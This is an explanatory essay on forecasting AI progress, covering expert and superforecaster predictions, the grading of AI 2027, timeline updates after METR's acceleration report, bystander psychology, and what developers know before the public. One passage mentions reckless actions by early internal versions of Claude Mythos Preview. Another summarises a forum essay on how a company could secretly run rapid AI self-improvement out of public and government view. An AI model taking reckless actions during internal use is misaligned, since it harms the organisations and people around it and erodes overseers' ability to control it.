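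In February 2026 the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group about AI's ability to forecast. Their median date for AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy, was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many superforecasters expected AI to win early because of the test's design. ForecastBench compares AI with a human score from 2024, has many questions on weather, sports and finance, and gives AI systems repeated attempts.

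Even a forecast of 2028 may prove too late. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute found the best AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin that chance could easily explain. The professionals had won clearly in the second quarter of 2025. AI has not yet beaten skilled forecasters in these tests, but the results make the median expert's forecast of 2030 look cautious.

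### Predictions for 2025

People who follow AI closely have done better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was unusually bullish.

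| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
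| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts are impressive, but some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Those respondents had much less progress left to predict on that benchmark. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been better than it looks, because faulty checks in the test may have kept models from legitimately scoring above about 84%.

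Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey used annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12), and its starting figure was out of date. The correct total by December 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in the year. Tripling the correct figure would still give only $19 billion, and revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

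Cotra came third in the contest but still made the same mistake. In her review of her 2025 predictions, also on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she had expected revenue of about $17 billion. She was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3. She noted that people are usually thought to do the reverse, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating AI's practical use.

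For the end of 2026, she predicted a best ECI score of 169. GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September, so this forecast looks close. She also predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, which METR could not have measured reliably with the tasks it had in May. She gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do almost all AI research and development without human staff.

Some public predictions about 2025 failed more clearly. *2025 in AI predictions* judges Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human to be mostly false. It also records a 60% forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics. No such model did, though well-calibrated 60% forecasts fail 40% of the time.

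### Grading AI 2027

The best-known detailed forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The project included numerical predictions so that it could check the scenario later. Its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

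Progress on individual measures differed widely from the average. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than the scenario's leading company. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was either on schedule or a third behind, because the scenario's published graph contained an error and did not match its underlying model.

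The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop those seven from dominating. Giving each prediction equal weight raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%.

Uplift, the speed-up that people get from working with AI, received a particularly low mark. After publication, the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. By the revised estimate, uplift at the end of the year was roughly at the level they had first assumed for the start. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that this revision, rather than slow growth since then, explained most of the low mark. Nobody had a reliable baseline for uplift, so the comparison is unreliable too.

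### Timelines that move both ways

The AI Futures Project has also changed its forecasts repeatedly. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. The forecasts then moved earlier. They are for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep if it had to give up either its human software engineers or the use of AI for coding. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 at the start of 2026, and mid-2028 by the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in April.

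In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave these dates for an automated coder, assuming that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

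Part of the calculation can be checked by hand. If programmers work U times as fast with AI as without it, the extra speed is U − 1, which is assumed to double at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current U of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a U of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Small disagreements about the inputs move the date a long way. With a doubling time of eight months, the date becomes the middle of 2029. If the current U were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be the spring of 2030 even with a doubling time of five months.

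On 10 November, less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they meant a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder than automated coding, for which Lifland's median had been January 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

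The main reason was METR's report of 5 November, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

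They then projected it forward in several ways. Most of the simple methods gave dates in 2027, but one based on how much faster employees said they worked gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. Adding an estimate for May made the median later, because it meant progress had accelerated more slowly. The results roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence because much of it rests on data from the same company. The authors warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they thought these were unlikely to change the main conclusion.

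Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks people who sharply changed their minds should have done so months earlier, when developers were already saying much the same about their internal progress. Naam concludes nearly the opposite and says his company data contradict forecasts including AI 2027.

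### Which quantities experts underestimate

The clearest underestimate in recent forecasts is of revenue. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years predicted only about half the revenue that three companies would have one year later. AI 2027 came much closer in its forecast for OpenAI alone, but was still slightly low.

Experts also underestimated scores on language and mathematics benchmarks by wide margins until 2022, and the median LEAP expert still does. Forecasters who follow AI closely had largely corrected this error in their predictions for 2025, and some overestimated instead. The correction may not have lasted. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 performed well above its author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again after he had seen those two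 models.

By contrast, the available forecasts were more often too high than too low about AI's physical skills, how much it would help programmers in 2025, and how quickly the public would come to see technology as the country's main problem.

Very few people had quantified the acceleration itself before METR published its report. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress in 2026 to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. If METR's central estimate is right, these expectations were all too low. But METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

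## Why do people with the same evidence recognise a change at different times?

In late 2026 Mowshowitz and Naam looked at much the same charts and drew nearly opposite conclusions about where AI research was heading. Some explanations for such disagreements are psychological. People may hide their worry, misjudge fast growth or forget what they once said would impress them. Other explanations concern the evidence itself, since a better test score can mean a great deal for one kind of work and very little for another.

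### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, the researchers piped white smoke through a vent in the wall and watched through a one-way mirror to see whether anyone would report it.

| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
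| One student alone | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

If each student in a group of three had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did so in only three of the eight groups. The samples were small, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. Students who didn't report the smoke said afterwards that they had thought it was steam, smog or vapour from the air conditioning. Almost all of them claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room.

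Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thinks each student was trying to look calm while checking how the others were reacting. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

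He argues that no AI achievement will play this role for AGI, so people who plan to start safety work once AGI is clearly close are waiting for a signal that won't come. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers learn that aliens will land in thirty years. Anyone who says it is too early to prepare should be able to say what they will do later, and when.

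Yudkowsky also claims that important inventions often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists. A reader in MetaFilter's discussion of the essay replied that the opposite was true of AI, which people had been predicting was ten years away since before the reader was born.

### How concern spreads without an alarm

Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers, accepts that embarrassment makes people slower to act, but in *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) she doubts that people need an alarm to act, or that alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was also ringing. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while the one surrounded by actors stayed. She suggests that when people do leave a building, it is often because someone in authority expects them to or because the noise is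 unbearable.

In Grace's account, concern usually builds step by step. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another says yes, and a third goes to look. Grace sees a similar pattern in the history of the ozone layer and of genetic engineering, where a few worried scientists investigated and gradually persuaded others. Once the worried people form a group, they can even win each other's approval for speaking up.

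When people wait for others to act first, small differences between them can change when a group responds. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one will act alone, another will act once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 end up acting. If the person who needed one example needs two instead, only the first person ever acts. Two professions with almost the same opinions about AI could respond to it years apart for a similar reason.

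Later research limits how far the smoke experiment applies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis that found the presence of others doesn't discourage people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and may encourage them. In security-camera footage of public violence from three countries, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. People seem to hold back mainly when they aren't sure anything is wrong.

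Embarrassment can explain the behaviour of an official who suspects that AI is moving fast but sees no colleague taking it seriously. It fits Narayanan and Mowshowitz poorly, since they have argued their views in public for years. It also cannot explain why the superforecasters in the 2021 contest underestimated progress in mathematics so badly, because they were competing to be accurate and had nothing to gain by looking calm.

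### Underestimating exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by the same proportion in each period. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five successive years and asked what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

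Suppose the best model's time horizon was 30 minutes four months ago and is one hour today. Someone who expects it to grow by another half hour every four months will predict 2.5 hours a year from now. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach eight hours by then. After the first four months, the two predictions are 1.5 and 2 hours, too close for METR to distinguish with its measurements. By the end of the year, the person who expected half-hour gains will probably feel that progress has suddenly accelerated, although the doubling time has not changed.

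The bias explains public surprise better than it explains disputes among specialists, who are used to plotting horizons on a logarithmic scale. Specialists can also have good reasons not to extend the trend, because money, electricity or training data may run short. Either the bias or such doubts could explain why the LEAP experts predicted a late date for an eight-hour horizon.

### When the standard moves

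People often stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that many people once expected to show that AGI was near. AI systems have since managed all of them, but this did not lead to general agreement that AGI was near.

Changing the standard for machine intelligence can be reasonable. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it could do nothing except play chess. People who are brilliant at chess can usually learn many other things, and Deep Blue showed that a machine could win without that ability. This gave people a good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. But someone who will never accept any evidence can also claim, each time a machine passes a test, that the test didn't measure general intelligence.

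One remedy is to choose the tests in advance. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who doubted that AGI was close, proposed a set of "canaries" to watch for as warning signs, including fully self-driving cars. In the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni*, one commenter objects that these signs help only if they appear well before AGI. Even an accurate sign would be useless if it appeared only a month before the danger.

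Lists of indicators can also be hard to score. In early 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* said that if AGI were only a few years away, the public should see major progress on many of its indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. One indicator was another big step in reasoning models during 2025, possibly with superhuman scores on FrontierMath. No model solved nearly all of that benchmark's hardest problems until 2026. Other indicators included at least one fundamental breakthrough a year and AI that adapts to a job like a new employee. People who disagreed about AI when the list appeared could easily disagree about whether those have happened.

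### Different work, different models

People also judge AI by the tasks they happen to give it. The table compares two imaginary models, an older one with a one-hour horizon and a newer one with a four-hour horizon, using the success curve from the earlier example of how horizons work.

| Length of task | Success with older model | Success with newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 90% | 97% |
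| 2 hours | 35% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 35% |

People who use AI for five-minute tasks may hardly notice an upgraded model, while people who give it two-hour tasks will find that it now completes most of them. Those still using the older model because it is free will have seen no progress.

When people notice a change depends as much on the kind of work they do as on its length. According to *What Indicators Should We Watch*, the reasoning models of late 2024 were mostly no better than earlier ones at problems without clear right answers, so a programmer could see a large improvement that a marketing manager did not. In an April 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said the consequences of mistakes matter too. He found AI tools for writing research reports more useful than shopping agents, because a person can correct a bad report but has to pay for a bad purchase.

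He also said he plays rock-paper-scissors with new models, letting the model go first, winning every time, and then asking why he is so good at it. One model replied that he must be good at reading robot minds. Someone who had seen only that exchange would have formed a very different impression of the model from someone who had watched it repair software.

The same person can take both rapid progress and persistent limitations seriously. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (March 2026), Peter Kirgis wrote that new capabilities had dramatically changed his timeline for major risks, but he also listed limitations that persisted. Later that year he led a study of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering for research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

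### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most influential argument against expecting sudden change comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a separate species. They consider AI important but call it "normal" because they expect people and institutions to shape its effects, which they think will take decades to unfold.

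In his slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, early adoption of those products, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations to them. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Benchmarks measure only the invention. Factories had electric motors for decades before they became much more productive, because their owners first had to rearrange buildings and work to suit the motors.

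Narayanan expects each later step to take time for reasons that a better model won't remove. An agent that works nine times out of ten may be impressive in a demonstration but useless for booking flights. To improve, it often has to fail at real tasks inside real organisations, and customers don't want to be affected by those failures. When AI takes over part of a job, the job tends to shift to whatever AI still can't do. A company run by AI would also have to compete with others using the same AI, so the AI's skill would give it no special advantage.

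Cotra's main reply is that dangerous uses can begin before the slowest adopters take up AI. Doctors and lawyers may take decades to change how they work, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. Developers might also use their best models mainly for AI research and put little effort into products. Outsiders would then see small economic effects until shortly before very large ones. She also suspects that models are unreliable because they lack one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes. If so, the unreliability could disappear quickly instead of one application at a time.

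*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, says the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and the reply's author admits to feeling the same. That may explain why some readers like the essay, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. Investors in AI companies have reasons to want the opposite to be true.

Evidence about adoption has not settled the matter. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But the leading developers' revenue has grown much faster than even enthusiasts predicted. Customers clearly find something worth paying for, though their spending does not show how much more they produce.

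Narayanan (2026) made an explicit exception to his own position in his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He called the framework correct unless some discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He said people should take that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's finding that AI had helped Anthropic progress about twice as fast is relevant to the exception, but it is much less relevant to how quickly hospitals or law firms will change, so someone can accept the finding and still expect adoption to take decades.

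Some people have poor reasons for accepting the thesis that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, noticed a surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. They found this strange and questioned how good people's evidence could be if one product update changed their view of AI's future. On METR's chart, GPT-5 was part of a period of unusually fast growth. The disappointed users seem to have compared it with its publicity rather than with this trend.

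### Is success half the time good enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks the time-horizon chart sets too low a bar because its headline measure requires a model to succeed only half the time. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised this objection in May 2025. Marcus repeated it in February 2026 in response to a widely read essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who had cited the chart without mentioning the 50% threshold.

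The usual reply is that requiring a higher success rate delays the date at which AI reaches a given task length but doesn't change how fast the horizon grows. If the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later, which is about nine months if each doubling takes four months.

The reply depends on the ratio staying the same, but in early 2026 the 50% horizon rose much faster than the 80% horizon. Extending the success curves to 99% gives horizons of about 46 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 and 19 seconds for the newer Opus 4.6. This drop is not evidence of a real decline, because METR's tasks can't measure such high success rates and one faulty task could change the result. It does show that the chart can't be used to judge near-perfect reliability.

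Whether an AI agent that succeeds half the time is useful depends largely on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose a job takes a person four hours, the agent gets it right half the time, and checking takes ten minutes. If the person redoes the failures, they spend an average of 2 hours and 10 minutes per job, saving almost half their time. If checking takes two hours, they save nothing. Programmers can often run automatic tests, whereas a lawyer may have to read every cited case. This could be one reason programmers noticed the latest progress earlier than many other professionals.

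### What changed Geoffrey Hinton's mind

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early research behind today's neural networks, left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer believed this. That May he estimated that it was now 5 to 20 years away, though "without much confidence".

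In interviews, Hinton mentioned that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had regarded as a test of real understanding. His main argument, which he set out for *MIT Technology Review*, was that GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, even though the largest language models had at most about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion. For decades he had assumed that AI would improve as it became more like the brain, but he now suspected that the models already had a better way of learning. Identical copies of a model can also share what each has learned much faster than people can teach one another.

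In this account, GPT-4's abilities mattered to Hinton because they contradicted a theory he had held for most of his career. The account doesn't mention trend lines or benchmark records. GPT-4 was available to the public, but someone who didn't hold that theory could have used it every day and had no reason to change their mind.

An obvious weakness in Hinton's argument is that language models are trained on vastly more text than any person could read, so they may know more even if they learn less from each page. Hinton answered that a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples, so it should be compared with an educated adult. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, knew the same models and much the same theory, but he continued to argue that systems trained mainly on text lack a basic understanding of the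 physical world.

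## What do developers know before everyone else?

Hinton and LeCun drew different conclusions about models that anyone could use. People inside AI companies also have evidence that almost nobody else can examine. Their lead depends on the kind of information, because companies announce some things within weeks and never reveal others.

### What companies keep private

METR's access to Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives some idea of what outsiders normally don't see. It included data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

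Outsiders usually learn about a new model when the company announces it, often with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and how the company tested it. Some models are never released. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included an Anthropic model from 2022 that was still unreleased. Even when a model is released, customers may get a more restricted version than staff have. Stix and colleagues explain that developers do research with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse even harmful requests. Staff can therefore see dangerous abilities that the public version is trained not to show.

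Companies also test a model repeatedly during training, so they know roughly how capable it is before it is finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says early signs in training were so strong that the company, for the first time, spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before making it widely available to staff. The card mostly reports results for the finished version. Outsiders hear even less about disappointing experiments. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris says he thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before he did that scaling up one method of training AI agents would not be enough for massive gains.

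Research methods tend to become public when a rival publishes or copies them. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, says people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. OpenAI was also secretive at first about training models to reason step by step, which other companies now do. Very little is public even now about how the leading companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values.

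Outsiders may never learn how a company divides its computing power between customers and research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* calls internal use "upstream" of public products. A company that moves computing power from customers to research this year may have much better products next year, and the public will see only the products.

Developers also have private information about how AI affects their own staff's work, even when the public can use the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that the extent of AI research automation matters whether or not the model is public. Anthropic monitors its research for signs of acceleration and gave METR some of the results in a confidential document, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the company's February 2026 risk report.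 In August Anthropic wrote a public risk report and a private one. The public learned in November that METR had compared the two and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

Incidents inside a company may become public only when it releases the model involved, if at all. Anthropic described some reckless actions by early internal versions of Mythos Preview in the model's system card, up to six weeks after staff began using the model. An incident that harms another organisation is harder to keep secret, because the victim can report it.

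### From first use to release

The table gives some of the few intervals on record.

| Model | Inside the company | In public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Anthropic model | As capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, according to an employee | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | 6 months |
| GPT-4 | Main training finished around August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice-imitating model | Finished in late 2022 | Early 2024 | More than a year |
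| o1 | Project existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff began using it on 24 February 2026 | Selected partners got it on 7 April 2026 | 42 days |

The first and third cases come from Stix and colleagues, the figures for GPT-4 and o1 from Shlegeris, and the dates for Mythos from its system card.

These intervals are hard to compare because they start at different points. The one for o1 starts with Q*, an earlier project that may have been far from a finished model. The one for Mythos starts when staff got access, by which time the people training it already knew it was unusually strong. Its end is also debatable, since the public got the test results on 7 April but Anthropic let only selected partners use Mythos Preview.

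The list is probably also unrepresentative, because it can't include models that nobody outside the developer has heard of. Epoch AI says, less precisely, that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement.

### Two and a half months ahead

Shlegeris has tried to estimate the overall advantage of being an insider. He imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company and a crystal ball that shows him what he would know as an outsider some months from now. For helping AI go well, he would find the two equally useful if the ball showed him about 2.5 months ahead. He isn't very sure of this figure. It is close to the median answer of the company employees he asked, but he knows of no proper survey.

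He gives several reasons why the number is so small. Employees learn only their own company's secrets, and not all of those, because companies restrict what each team can see. He guesses that a technical employee closes more than half the gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. Working inside a company doesn't always help people predict what will happen. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it. Competition also pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them.

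Shlegeris doubts that the leading companies have many important secret methods, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, are not far behind. An older estimate by Epoch AI put their average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its capability index. But at 15 points a year, 7 points is closer to six months of progress, so the lag is uncertain. Shlegeris adds that developers of open-weight models probably train them partly on the output of closed ones. If so, the models' scores overstate how much their developers have worked out for themselves.

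The figure of 2.5 months measures how useful inside information would be to Shlegeris, who is unusually well connected, rather than the age of the models the public uses. He talks to company researchers all the time, and some occasionally tell him things that sound like important trade secrets. A minister or reporter without those contacts would be further behind. He considers early knowledge of a model's abilities less important than knowledge of how companies train models to be safe and prevent misuse.

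The comparison may be inaccurate. An employee can run an experiment to answer a question, while the crystal ball shows only what other people decided to investigate. But employees who are confident in their company's methods may pay too little attention to good work elsewhere.

Shlegeris expects competition to shrink the advantage further in the short term. He thinks it could grow again if AI speeds up one company's research so much that its rivals fall well behind, because that company would then face less pressure to release its best models. There was some sign of longer waits before release by 5 November 2026, when Anthropic had yet to release three recent models, including one it had finished training in July.

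### Why the same delay hides more

A fixed delay hides more progress when progress is faster. At 15 points a year, close to the recent rate on Epoch's index, a three-month delay hides 3.75 points of progress. The table compares this pace with one twice as fast.

| Delay | Points hidden at 15 a year | Points hidden at 30 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 10 months | 12.5 | 25 |

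A company with a three-month delay would have to cut it to about six weeks to keep the gap at 3.75 points after the pace doubled. That might leave too little time for safety tests, especially tests by outside evaluators.

Progress comes in jumps, so the gap between developers and the public can briefly be much larger than average. At 15 points a year, models improve by less than 2 points during a 42-day delay. But according to the forum analysis, Mythos was about 8 points above Anthropic's previous best model, so the public was roughly that far behind while only Anthropic's staff could use it.

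If the delay stays at three months, outsiders see an acceleration three months late and then need time to measure it. If the delay grows, it can hide the acceleration completely. Suppose the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year on 1 January, and the delay grows from 3 months to 7.5 by the following 1 January. Outsiders would see a gain of 15 points over that year, the same as before the acceleration.

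On the first date, the public has the models the company had at the start of October. A year later, it has the models the company had in mid-May. Between October and mid-May, the company made three months of progress at the old pace, worth 3.75 points, and four and a half months at the new pace, worth 11.25. Public models have improved by 15 points in the year, the same as before, while the company's internal models have improved by 30. Someone who tested only public models would conclude that the pace had not changed.

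Anthropic's figures may show a much smaller effect of this kind. According to the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is well within METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), so it is only weak evidence that measuring public models alone understated the acceleration.

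### Could a company keep rapid self-improvement secret?

Stix and colleagues, who work mostly at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, think companies may eventually have strong reasons to stop releasing their best models. An AI that can do the work of scarce and expensive researchers may earn a company more by improving the next model than by serving customers. Selling it would also give competitors the same help. If the first company to build AGI is likely to take most of the market, companies also have reason to hide how close they are. A company that hid its progress could gain a great deal of economic and political power before any government noticed.

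The company Safe Superintelligence already says that its only product will be a safe superintelligence. If it keeps to that plan, the public will probably never use any of the models it builds along the way.

Many researchers expect other companies to move in the same direction. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. Twelve mentioned the advantage over competitors, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries.

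Ten interviewees, however, mentioned financial pressure to release models. One startup founder said AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see growing revenue. A company could relieve this pressure by selling a weaker model and keeping its best one unreleased. It can use the best model to train the weaker one, a process called distillation, so customers still see regular improvements.

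The forum essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers in more detail how a company might do it, and concludes that complete secrecy is somewhat unlikely but plausible. The most obvious difficulty is that hundreds of employees would normally know about such a large project. The essay suggests that AI systems would do most of the work instead. They can't tell friends about it, and the company can record everything they do and erase their memories. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, and the company could move everyone else to other projects to avoid a suspicious round of layoffs.

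Data centres are much harder to hide than software, and the largest are easy to see in satellite photographs. But a data centre serving millions of customers looks the same from above as one running AI researchers, and a company could build most of what it needed before the rapid growth began. An analyst might notice that a company had far more computing power than its customers could be using. To be confident, the analyst would need to know how many requests the company handles and how much computing each one takes, and the company could keep both figures private.

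The essay gives a rough guess that rapid self-improvement might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, with anything from $70 million to $2 trillion being plausible. Private investors have funded projects of that size before, such as the Channel Tunnel (about $21 billion in today's money) and the Gorgon natural-gas project in Australia ($54 billion). Those investors knew what they were paying for, but an AI company would have to persuade investors without showing its best work to the public, or fund the research from sales of its weaker models.

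Even with a smaller staff, someone might talk. Three of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that companies could keep their lead for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries. The essay's author replied that the public has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that it might ignore an employee who said the intelligence explosion had begun. A reader answered that the employee would need proof, such as records of the models doing research on their own.

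A company might not have to keep the secret for very long. In the essay's scenario, rapid growth takes only a few months, and Shlegeris says OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. But o1 was one project, and nobody has shown that a company could hide a change in all of its research for that long.

Anthropic withheld the details of what was speeding up its progress, but it did not try to hide the speedup itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish said those details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic did not need the essay's elaborate precautions to keep them private, because it had the right to redact them from METR's report.

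## How far can developers' own reports be trusted?

Anthropic withheld the details of what was speeding up its research, but it publishes figures on how much of the work AI does. Google publishes a similar figure for code.

| Figure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of Google's new code generated by AI | 50%, early 2026 | 75%, April 2026 |
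| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

All three have risen steeply, but none of them measures how fast the company's models are improving.

### How much of the code AI writes

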